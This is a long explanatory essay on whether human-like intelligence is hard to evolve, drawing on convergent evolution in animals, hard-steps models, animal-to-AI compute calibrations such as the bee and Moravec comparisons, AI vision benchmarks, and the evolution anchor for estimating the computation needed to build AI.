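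The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many examples of convergence. Marsupials and placental mammals both produced sabre-toothed predators, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reports that he considers human-like intelligence both predictable and probable. The paper also distinguishes how readily lineages evolve towards a way of life from how many lineages that way of life can support at once. Evolution might converge strongly on human-like intelligence and still produce only one example at a time, a pattern we would also expect from preemption.

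Lineweaver disagrees with both Sagan and Conway Morris. He compares the supposed trend towards larger brains to a trend towards longer noses. Elephants have the longest noses of any living animal, so an elephant that traced its ancestry through the fossil record would find noses getting steadily longer. Humans make the same mistake when they trace the history of large brains, because they chose the trait for being extreme in their own species.

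We can avoid this selection effect by excluding our own lineage. Lineweaver did so and found that relative brain size had increased in birds, dolphins, and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals, but had stayed roughly the same in most other lineages. He thinks even those three increases are weak evidence about other planets, because the lineages share most of their evolutionary history. The lineages that evolved eyes, for example, have been separate for only about 500 million of life's roughly 4 billion years, or 12 per cent, and they inherited the same genes for building light-sensitive cells. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited the same ways of adjusting a mammalian brain.

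The 12 per cent seems a poor measure of how much of the evolution of intelligence was shared, because there were no animals for most of those 4 billion years. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses may not have had a brain, in which case nearly all the brain evolution in the two lineages was separate. Lineweaver's argument is much stronger for dolphins, because our last common ancestor with them had a complete mammalian brain.

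Lineweaver's other argument is that no species besides humans has built a radio telescope, although dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years and octopuses, by his count, have had 600 million years to build one.

### A recent and repeated rise

Octopus intelligence may be far younger than 600 million years. Mussini, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, argues that the octopus lineage split from ours that long ago but became intelligent much later. The nautilus, which still resembles early cephalopods, has a fairly simple brain. The ancestors of octopuses and squid reduced or lost their shells within the last 360 million years, which may have made them more vulnerable to fish and so favoured quicker learning. The folded brains of some modern octopuses probably evolved later still.

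Mussini finds a similar pattern in other animals. The table uses the encephalisation quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for an animal of its size. An average mammal has an EQ of 1. The figures for monkeys and apes are also corrected for relatedness between species.

| Lineage | Early EQ | Later EQ | When most of the rise occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales and dolphins | 0.47 | 4 to 5 in dolphins | the last 35 million years |
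| Elephants | 0.2 | about 2 | the last 30 million years |
| New World monkeys | about 1 | 3 to 4 in capuchins and spider monkeys | the last 27 million years |
| Old World monkeys and apes | about 1 | 3 to 4 in most apes | the last 18 million years |

Crows and parrots evolved encephalization quotients (EQs, which measure brain size relative to that expected for body size) comparable to those of apes. Parrots' bodies shrank relative to their brains, while crows' bodies and brains both grew, with the brains growing faster. EQ is a rough guide to ability, as brain volume is in fossil humans, but in these groups higher EQ accompanies tool use, social life and learned traditions.

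Mussini counts at least eight separate origins of social, tool-using intelligence in the last 100 million years: octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. The first of these took animals more than 400 million years to evolve. Three of the eight are primate groups that share many features, and not every octopus is social, so eight is a high estimate. But even the four most distantly related groups would be strong evidence that this level of intelligence is not extremely improbable for animals on Earth.

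The clustering may not need a special cause. If intelligence rises and falls at random in every lineage but cannot go below zero, the highest level reached by any lineage will tend to rise over time, as a few drift far from the starting point. If the number of species also grows exponentially, more lineages can drift that far, and clever animals will appear at an increasing rate. Mussini thinks this fits the record better than an environmental trigger. Global cooling, for instance, doesn't explain why parrots became clever in the tropics, probably before the climate cooled. But the model depends on species numbers having grown exponentially, and palaeontologists disagree about whether they did.

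The same record makes an earlier civilisation on Earth unlikely, even if its traces would no longer be recognisable. Mussini argues that the species responsible should have had relatives with fairly large brains, and palaeontologists have found no plausible candidates. The troodontids had the largest relative brain size of any dinosaurs outside the bird lineage, about the same as that of ostriches and chickens.

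Mussini concludes that most planets with complex animals should eventually produce a species capable of building a civilisation. On this view, an earlier transition, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, keeps civilisations rare. The argument relies on the eight origins and on how quickly humans followed. Our ancestors went from an ape-like animal to a civilisation in less than 10 million years, whereas the major transitions were hundreds of millions of years apart.

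The speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten million years is how long the successful lineage took after its split with chimpanzees, not how long an improbable event would usually take to happen in any of the clever lineages. A better starting point is the appearance of social, tool-using animals, which Mussini puts at 100 million years ago or less, with perhaps 1,200 million years of suitable conditions still to come. If the last step was hard, it was equally likely to happen at any time in those 1,300 million years. If it was easy, the average wait that best fits the date is 100 million years, which makes the date about five times as probable as it would be if the step was hard. The early arrival therefore favours an easy last step by at most 5 to 1.

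### Luck inherited from a common ancestor

Lineages that evolved intelligence independently can still have inherited the same improbable precondition from a common ancestor. Suppose that only one early nervous system in a billion can develop into a clever brain, but that once a planet has such a nervous system, many lineages become clever. Every observer will then live on one of those rare planets and find several kinds of clever animal there. Observers would find the same thing if every early nervous system could develop into a clever brain. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1, however many clever species there are, because convergence is evidence only about what happened after the lineages split.

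Eyes show how this could happen. They evolved with very different structures in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, including PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an equally obscure feature of the worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses could have made later intelligence possible.

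They treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, and so as something that might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The single origin is now less certain. In 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly, a simple marine animal, that its ancestors had evolved neurons separately from ours. Biologists still dispute this. Comb jellies have no brain, so even if Moroz is right, they show only that neurons are not extremely hard to evolve, not that most kinds of neuron could support a crow's intelligence.

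Octopuses are the most informative animals here because they share the least evolutionary history with us. Elephants and dolphins inherited the same basic mammalian brain that we did, so any luck involved in producing it is common to all three lineages.

### Luck shared through the Earth

The lineages also share a planet whose geology, orbit or history might be unusually favourable to intelligence, and convergence could not reveal that either. The most specific suspicion is about the extinction 66 million years ago, which killed the dinosaurs other than birds. Relative brain size in land animals seems to have risen little during the age of dinosaurs, and the large increases in mammals and birds came afterwards. Perhaps dinosaurs were holding other animals back, and intelligence required an impact large enough to remove them but small enough to spare the lineages that could later evolve it.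 Crows and elephants would then owe their intelligence to the same lucky accident as we do, and would be poor evidence that it evolves easily.

Mussini replies that the brain increases came too late for the extinction to have directly caused them. Mammals' bodies grew quickly once the dinosaurs had gone, but their brains began to catch up only about 10 million years later and took tens of millions of years more to reach modern levels. The delay doesn't rule out the extinction as a necessary condition, since a lineage may need a long time to exploit an opportunity. However, birds are descended from dinosaurs, so nothing about a dinosaur's brain prevented its descendants from becoming as clever as apes.

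Octopuses would be the best check on this explanation, because the loss of land dinosaurs should have mattered much less on the sea floor. But their soft brains leave almost no fossils, so we can't tell how much of their intelligence is older than the extinction. Shared luck of this kind is the least worrying weakness in the argument about AI, because AI development doesn't depend on an asteroid impact.

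### From clever animals to a civilisation

Crow intelligence might also be an evolutionary dead end. Shulman and Bostrom compare this possibility to chess programs, which beat human players but use methods that cannot easily be adapted to other tasks. Crows and octopuses are far more versatile than chess programs, but their brains could still rely on methods that stop working well as the brain grows. The differences between bird and mammal neurons make this harder to rule out. If those methods don't scale, how easily crow intelligence evolved is only weak evidence of how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

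No other lineage has evolved human-level intelligence. Neanderthals may have come close, but they shared most of their evolution with us. The trait that most clearly separates humans from other animals is open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. Mussini considers it the minimum requirement for a civilisation that could be seen from another star. Crows don't have to invent every tool from nothing, and regional differences in the tools of New Caledonian crows suggest that they may have made some improvements over the generations, though these seem to stop after a few steps.

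Some of the ingredients of human intelligence may be more widespread than researchers once thought. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues taught bumblebees to open a two-step puzzle box that gave a reward only after the second step. Untrained bees learned to open it from the trained ones, although no bee had worked it out alone. Learning something too difficult to invent alone is part of cumulative culture, though this result doesn't show that bees can keep building on what they learn. Mills and colleagues note that many human abilities exist to a lesser degree in other species, and consider it uncertain whether human intelligence was a hard step.

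A letter in the journal Inference describes one way the human case could be rare without requiring an improbable mutation. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, a species' brain grows to match the knowledge it can acquire and the energy that knowledge helps it obtain. In humans, this became a runaway process: more knowledge provided the energy for larger brains, which could hold more knowledge. The process starts only under a narrow set of conditions. How often lineages meet those conditions is unknown, so the hypothesis doesn't settle how likely human-like intelligence was to evolve.

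The failure of other clever animals to build civilisations is weaker evidence than Lineweaver suggests. On Mussini's dates, the separate histories of cleverness in parrots, crows, dolphins, elephants and the two groups of monkeys add up to very roughly 100 million years. We can't count our own success, because we were bound to observe it. With no successes in the other 100 million years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number is about three, or one every 33 million years per lineage. With six such lineages alive at once, a new civilisation could still arise every 6 million years on average. The figure is crude, since each lineage contains many species, but the absence of civilisations among these animals is compatible with the last step being either fairly easy or almost impossible.

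### The stretch that the evidence covers

Shulman lists three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily from a worm-like ancestor. A hard step may lie between the intelligence of crows or octopuses and ours. Or the ancestor's brain design may, by luck, have been unusually easy to extend. Convergent evolution is strong evidence only against a hard step between that ancestor and animals such as crows and octopuses.

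Suppose you initially give a 20 per cent probability to a hard step before the worm-like ancestor, 20 per cent to one between the ancestor and crow-level intelligence, 20 per cent to one after that, and 40 per cent to none at all. Convergence nearly rules out the second possibility and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the probability of no hard step rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If engineers can ignore anything that happened before the first nervous systems, the probability of a hard step that matters to them falls from 40 to 25 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom likewise consider the evidence significant only to the extent that the developments relevant to AI came after nervous systems appeared.

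How much of the path to human intelligence an animal's convergent evolution covers depends on when its lineage separated from ours. Octopuses cover the longest stretch, from a simple nervous system more than 560 million years ago to problem-solving and tool use. Crows and parrots cover the last 320 million years, and elephants and dolphins roughly the last 100 million. Neanderthals provide some evidence about the last half million years.

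That leaves about 5 million years, between our ancestors' split from chimpanzees and their split from Neanderthals, for which no lineage outside our own ancestry, living or extinct, provides a clear independent test. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size during that time. Under the hard-steps model, at most one hard step occurred in that period, provided that new abilities were not easily lost.

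## Animal abilities as calibration points for AI

No other lineage clearly tests how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve in the five million years after our ancestors split from chimpanzees, but AI engineering might provide a different kind of test. Engineers have rebuilt many of the abilities that evolution produced, and Shulman and Bostrom ended their paper by suggesting that computer scientists study how easily ordinary programming can do this. The method is to choose an animal ability as a calibration point, estimate what evolution needed to reach it, find out when AI matched it and with what resources, and extrapolate to humans.

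What evolution needed could mean years, neurons, or the computation an animal's brain does during a task or a lifetime. Most attempts use computation, because computers do it too. If a machine matches an animal with a fraction f of the computation, the simplest extrapolation is

computation for human-level AI ≈ f × computation of a human brain

Animals raise the sample above one, but extra calibration points help less than one might hope. Suppose f varies between abilities with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. The typical error of a forecast from n calibration points is then

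s × √(1 + 1/n)

If s is 2, a forecast from one ability will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly 700, and a forecast from four by a factor of about 170. Even with unlimited calibration points, the typical error would be a factor of 100, because human-level intelligence may differ from the average ability as much as the other abilities do.

The selection effect does not apply to abilities that bees, crows and octopuses evolved after their lineages split from ours. Lizards, mice and monkeys share much more of our evolutionary history than bees do, so the effect applies to more of their abilities.

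The selection effect doesn't bias an estimate of how much computation a living mouse's brain does, but it matters when we extrapolate the ratio from animals to humans. If the last step to human intelligence took extreme luck, engineers might match evolution on every animal ability and still fail at that step. The extrapolation assumes that the last step didn't take such luck, and we can't establish that from the human case.

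### Honeybees and image classifiers

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy compared the computation AI models use with that of the human brain to forecast when AI would transform the economy. As support, she argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used about as much computation. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern posting as guicost, checked the claim that December in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*.

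Shor compared bees and machines on few-shot image classification, or sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Shaowu Zhang, Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, with sugar solution behind the one that matched. After about 80 rewarded visits over three days, the experimenters stopped offering exact matches, so a bee shown one star-shaped flower had to choose a different star-shaped flower over a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They had done no better at exact matching, and Shor suspected that the pictures looked too small to the bees, at roughly 20 by 20 pixels of bee vision.

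Shor compared the bees with a 2019 model by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues, which scored 72.8 per cent when choosing among five categories for 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five choices. Other models scored about 90 per cent, but Lee's was the closest to the bees.

The table gives the steps of the computing estimate in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.

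| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^9 connections × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP per second |
| Neurons "deciding" whether to fire | 10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^10 FLOP per second |
| Share for visual learning, about a third of the brain | 4 × 10^9 FLOP per second |
| Bee, at five seconds per picture | 2 × 10^10 FLOP |
| Lee's model, per picture | 2 × 10^7 FLOP |

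The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as much computation as the model. The five seconds was a guess, and Shor took the figures for each neuron and connection from Joe Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, which gives wide ranges. With all of those figures at the low end of their ranges, the bee used only about 17 times as much computation as the model, and with all of them at the high end, about 90,000 times as much.

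Applying the factor of 1,000 to the human brain implied that transformative AI would need 10^10 to 10^14 FLOP per second, well below Cotra's central estimate of 10^16. Using the factor in Cotra's forecast moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor distrusted such a large change and suggested 2045.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the model only classifies pictures, while a bee's brain does far more. A bee may also recognise the right picture but land somewhere else. Shah guessed that a transformative model would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, not 1,000 times less. Another reader pointed out that the estimate covered only running the model, although training takes most of the computation. The model had first learned from tens of thousands of labelled pictures, and Shor agreed that bees need far fewer examples.

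The choice of task can matter more than any of these corrections. Shor notes that people use a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers. Calibrating on addition would imply that human-level AI needs less than one operation per second. Shor excluded arithmetic because it has little to do with transforming the economy, and considered few-shot learning more relevant because it requires learning something new. But Shor chose few-shot learning mainly because researchers had already tested both bees and machines on it.

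Later models fit Shor's low figure better than such a rough comparison would suggest. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of a word. That requires roughly 7 × 10^10 FLOP, so writing 50 tokens a second takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, within Shor's range. This does not confirm the forecast, because the model did not match humans in every field. Training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as a human brain would do in a century at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 per second. It also took nearly 15 trillion tokens of text, tens of thousands of times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Like the classifier, the model took little compute to run but needed far more examples than an animal does.

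### Moravec's ladder of brains

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calibrated computers against the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points ten times a second. Efficient robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. Moravec thought AI had made so little progress because most researchers from 1960 to 1990 had worked with about 1 MIPS, which by this measure was barely enough to match an insect.

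The result depends on the method of scaling up from the retina. In an earlier calculation, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons instead of volume and got an estimate a tenth as large. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites in defence of such forecasts, was 100 times Moravec's 1998 figure. Kurzweil combined it with the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029.

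Moravec later arranged the animals into a timetable for robots in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*.

| Level | MIPS | What the robots would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard, by 2010 | 20,000 | simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 100,000 | learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | rehearse actions in simulation and learn by imitation |
| Human, by 2040 | 100 million | abstract and generalise |

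Moravec's hardware forecast was good. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) before 2030, and by 2025 a top graphics card could do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, though these are simpler than general-purpose instructions. His timetable for robots was much less accurate. No general-purpose household robot arrived by 2010, and by 2023, when language models could summarise an argument or write a program, no robot on sale could tidy an ordinary house. Machines could handle abstraction, which Moravec had put last, before they could do many of the chores he had put in the earliest stage.

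Moravec had expected the lower levels to provide a foundation. In replies to commentators, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that early AI researchers had been wrong to think they could get full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface" of thought. He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and that reproducing it would take enormous computing power and stored knowledge. Language models did need both, but they did not first acquire an animal's skills. They learned mostly from text, which records what people consciously think.

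The ladder also lacks a common scale of ability. Moravec rated Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, as equal to a housefly because both had about 100 MIPS of computing power. But a housefly can't follow a motorway and Navlab couldn't find food or escape a predator, so the equal rating is almost no guide to what either could do. A language model is even harder to place, because it can write software but may fail at visual tasks that a monkey could probably manage.

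### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had improved perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas calculation had never mattered for survival. People therefore do arithmetic slowly, with billions of neurons badly suited to it, so computers easily outperform them.

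The table compares the two orders. The evolutionary dates are approximate. The machine perception milestone comes from Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), the movement milestone from Scientific American, and the 1996 proof from Moravec. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 2026 progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow.

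| Ability | In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | image-forming eyes, over 500 million years ago | outlining objects in photographs as well as people do, 2010s |
| Movement | crawling and swimming animals, over 500 million years ago | driving 132 miles across a desert, 2005 |
| Social learning | many lineages, at uncertain dates | learning from human text on a large scale, from about 2018 |
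| Language | disputed, perhaps a few hundred thousand years ago | fluent answers to questions, by early 2023 |
| Mathematics | written records, about 5,000 years ago | arithmetic, 1940s; the Robbins conjecture, 1996; formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, 2026 |

AI can appear to have acquired human abilities either in the order they evolved or in reverse, depending on how difficult a version of each ability is counted. If arithmetic counts as mathematics, machines acquired the youngest human ability first, as the paradox would suggest. A program also proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years, long before machines used language fluently. But if the standard is progress on a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes, AI reached it after fluent language, and language also came before mathematics in human evolution. Perception tasks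 vary just as widely in difficulty. Programs could read most printed text by the end of the 1980s, but in 2026 leading models still could not reliably follow a rope through a tangle.

Vision was nevertheless a clear weakness in 2026. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people find easy and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols. But the researchers kept only those original questions that at least one of five models had failed, so the 73 per cent applies to a set chosen to be difficult for AI.

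*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people and found consistent weaknesses. The gap is clearest on tasks that require looking repeatedly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) included tasks such as tracing a rope through its crossings and counting patches of cloth with a particular outline. A short description of such a picture loses the details needed for the answer. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent, and more reasoning barely improved the scores. Coding agents that wrote their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent.

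Two other studies looked at why models fail. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on tests of visual intuition, and attributed 53 per cent to perception, 41 per cent to inferring something the picture didn't show and 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gave models correct written descriptions of the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. The models then solved many, but not all, of the problems they had previously failed. The study did not test any leading commercial models.

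Moravec proposed a test of his assumption that enough computing power would eventually produce human-level abilities. The assumption would be wrong if machines with enough power to match a whole brain still lacked some human or animal skill. Leading models fail at tracing a rope, even though they run on hardware more powerful than his estimate for a brain. But this failure may come from how they process pictures, since they convert an image once into a fixed set of tokens, whereas people keep moving their eyes. It would be premature to conclude that the models are missing a principle of intelligence.

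### Whether evolutionary age predicts difficulty

Moravec's explanation implies that older abilities should be harder for engineers to match, because evolution has had longer to improve them. The evidence for a general rule is weak. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it mostly reflects which problems researchers choose to work on, and that it can't predict what AI will do next. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines attract little attention, and researchers have less reason to attempt tasks that seem hopeless for both, which leaves the surprising cases. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argues that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite. Erdil also describes the correlation as weak at best, though he still uses the paradox to speculate about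 which jobs will be hard to automate.

The recent vision tests have a similar bias, because their designers looked for tasks that people find easy. A test of matching thousands of strangers' faces or reading blurred number plates might favour machines. Detecting light and keeping a steady temperature are also ancient abilities, and engineers mastered both long before computers.

Other explanations fit the main examples at least as well. A computer can check a proof or score a chess game, so a program can practise without a human judge. Because mathematics and chess are both recent human activities and easy to check, we can't tell from their early automation which property mattered. Text is also more plentiful than records of what hands feel as they fold laundry. Recognising objects is a better test, because it is an ancient ability for which the internet supplied millions of labelled examples.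 Machines became good at it in the 2010s, before they could hold a conversation. That suggests the supply of data matters more than evolutionary age, although it is only one case.

An ability's age could also be used to measure how long it took to evolve, rather than how long evolution spent improving it, but the date of a hard step doesn't indicate how hard it was. Language, for example, may have appeared within a few million years because it was easy to evolve or because our ancestors were lucky.

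### AI as a possible second case

AI's success can also be evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. This is an argument from Shulman and Bostrom's definitions, not an established result. Hard Intelligence includes the claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, and that claim loses support if engineers obtain broad abilities from fairly general methods. The selection effect does not guarantee such success, because we could have existed in a world where every attempt at AI failed.

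The hypothesis that workable algorithms are rare loses more support the less help the engineers had. Suppose that engineers would have reached today's level of AI with probability 0.8 if workable algorithms are plentiful. If such algorithms are rare, engineers could still have succeeded by drawing on human intelligence, which already exists. If the probability of that is 0.4, their success favours plentiful algorithms by only 2 to 1, but if it is 0.01, the ratio is 80 to 1.

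There are good reasons to take the higher figure seriously. Copying intelligence can be easy even if it was hard to produce the first time. People designed today's AI systems, drew some ideas from the brain, and trained the systems on what billions of other people had written. Evolution had no intelligent designer, and no animal had such a record to learn from. Unlike the intelligence of an octopus, an AI that learned to reason from human text is therefore not an independent second origin of intelligence.

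But people also learn from other people. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes culture as a way for each generation to give the next better "training data". Few people would discover arithmetic without it, let alone algebra. Access to human culture isn't enough by itself, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs but never a full language. A language model can therefore extract something from human examples that a chimpanzee's brain can't. The model needs vastly more examples than a child, but its success is some evidence that algorithms capable of absorbing human culture are not extremely rare.

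Similar networks and training methods have worked for text, images, sound and protein structures, and several different network designs can produce fluent language. This variety also suggests that workable algorithms are not rare, as they might well be if only one intricate design had succeeded after thousands of attempts. However, these methods are not separate discoveries in the way that eyes in separate lineages are, because they all came from human researchers, who share ideas and copy what works.

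The animal record is weakest for language and mathematics, and these are also the abilities about which AI gives the least independent evidence. Perception, memory and simple tool use evolved repeatedly in animals, but nonhuman animals have no equivalent of language or mathematics. AI systems have both, but learned them largely from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero relied less on human knowledge when it mastered chess, Go and shogi in 2017, because it learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games. Its designers still supplied the rules and the learning method, and it could only play games. A system that acquired broad intelligence in a simulated world, without human text and with little human design, would be much closer to a second independent origin of intelligence.

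Even that would not show how often intelligence evolves on planets with life. Even if many workable algorithms exist, evolution might rarely reach them, because a larger brain uses more energy and every intermediate stage has to survive and reproduce. Engineers can fund an unprofitable intermediate stage and keep working on a design that would have died out in the wild.

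## Evolution's total computation as a ceiling on the cost of AI

Engineers who didn't know how to design an intelligent machine could, in principle, copy evolution. They would simulate a large population of simple nervous systems, keep the variants that behaved most intelligently, and repeat until one was as intelligent as a human. Shulman and Bostrom call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It assumes that computers will soon be able to do as much searching as natural selection did, and that natural selection didn't need extraordinary luck.

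The same reasoning sets an upper limit on the computation needed to build AI, because engineers would choose another method only if it needed less than rerunning evolution. Forecasters have used this limit as a pessimistic case, since it should hold even if every cleverer approach fails.

### Counting neurons

To select for intelligence, a simulation has to run each candidate's brain, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. There are about 10^19 insects. Most of the smaller ones may have only a few thousand neurons, but Shulman and Bostrom generously gave every insect the 100,000 of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, because before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

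Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running 10^9 times faster than real time, so the computer's speed must be

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per neuron per second

The last number depends on how much detail the simulation needs.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
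| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one appears to be an error, because their inputs imply about 10^34. At 10^31, each neuron would get one operation every 17 minutes of simulated time, a thousandth of what their least demanding model requires.

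The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of such progress would not be enough. A century would multiply the speed by about 10^15, which roughly reaches the printed low end. Reaching 10^34 operations per second would take about 120 years, and 10^44 about 190.

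### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her largest estimate, the evolution anchor, is the total computation of all animal brains since the first neurons:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

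The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a worm with a few thousand connections between its neurons. Seven billion human brains do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were far fewer humans for almost all of the period. The inputs are heavily rounded. Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

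Cotra's figure is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed, which can be converted to a total by running their imagined computer for the one year they assume. This gives 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51, with the low end corrected. The low end is within a factor of about three of Cotra's figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because one estimate is based on insects and the other on worms.

### What an engineer could save, and what the count leaves out

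Natural selection was an inefficient way to search for intelligence. A large brain uses a lot of energy and matures slowly, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it learns anything useful. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as those that help immune systems and parasites compete with each other, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, using tests that gradually get harder. Cotra adds that they could use much smaller populations and a less noisy measure of ability than survival.

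Shulman and Bostrom thought the reduction in computation might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good basis for choosing. With 25 orders of magnitude taken off the corrected low end, simulating evolution would take about three seconds on the K computer, but with 5 taken off the high end, it would still be far from feasible. Cotra deducted nothing, partly to make up for computation she might have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

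A potentially much larger omission is the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, an objection Nuño Sempere raised in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of this computation. By its figures, running the game Minecraft or a model of the atmosphere for the whole period would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 operations, which is negligible beside 10^41. But that covers only one such world, and a single game of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 animals. If each animal needed as much computation as its own copy of the game, simulating the environment would take about 5 × 10^48 operations.

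Another estimate in their collection assumes that individual atoms are simulated and reaches 10^60. That level of detail seems unnecessary, since Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they would evolve in real time, which might take millions of years.

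Ege Erdil based his estimate on the energy that the Earth receives and radiates rather than on a count of animals. He calculated how much computation physics would allow with that energy, then reduced the result for various inefficiencies, which gave about 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40.

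### Correcting the ceiling for luck

All these figures are for a single history, and one may not be enough. If only one Earth-like history in 10^k produces human-level intelligence, engineers would need 10^k attempts on average, so

expected cost = cost of one history × 10^k

If k is 3, Cotra's ceiling rises from 10^41 to 10^44. Under Hard Intelligence, k is 1,000 and the ceiling is far too high to be useful. Because of the selection effect, we can use the Earth's history to estimate how much computation an attempt takes but not the number of attempts, so there is no ceiling without a limit on k.

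Erdil raised this problem in a forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The AI researcher John Schulman replied that one long search is far more useful than many short ones, because each fresh start loses the advances already made. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so engineers facing n equally hard steps could run a single history about 10^(k/n) times as long instead of 10^k separate histories.

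Erdil then used an estimate, from a model by Hanson, that one civilisation that expands through space arises for every 10^20 planets. With ten hard steps, the computation required would rise only 100-fold, but with two it would rise by a factor of 10^10, and with one by a factor of 10^20. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

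That limit may not hold, because it assumes that the steps are equally hard. Suppose there are two steps, and within the normal time one has a chance of 1 in 10^18 and the other 1 in 100. The chance of completing both is still roughly 1 in 10^20, but the engineers would have to run the history about 10^18 times as long, rather than 10^10. The dates in the fossil record can't show how the difficulty is divided between the steps. Extra time also doesn't help if evolution gets stuck in a dead end and has to be started again. Erdil also pointed out that k could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe, in which case even a correction that grows slowly with k has no upper limit.

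### What limits the number of attempts

SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, gives the tightest limit. It makes each value of k less probable in proportion to how rare intelligence would be. If every k from 0 to 1,000 started out equally probable, SIA would put 90 per cent of the probability below k = 1. The median correction would then be a factor of two, but the average would be about 2,300 because large values of k, though improbable, imply very large corrections.

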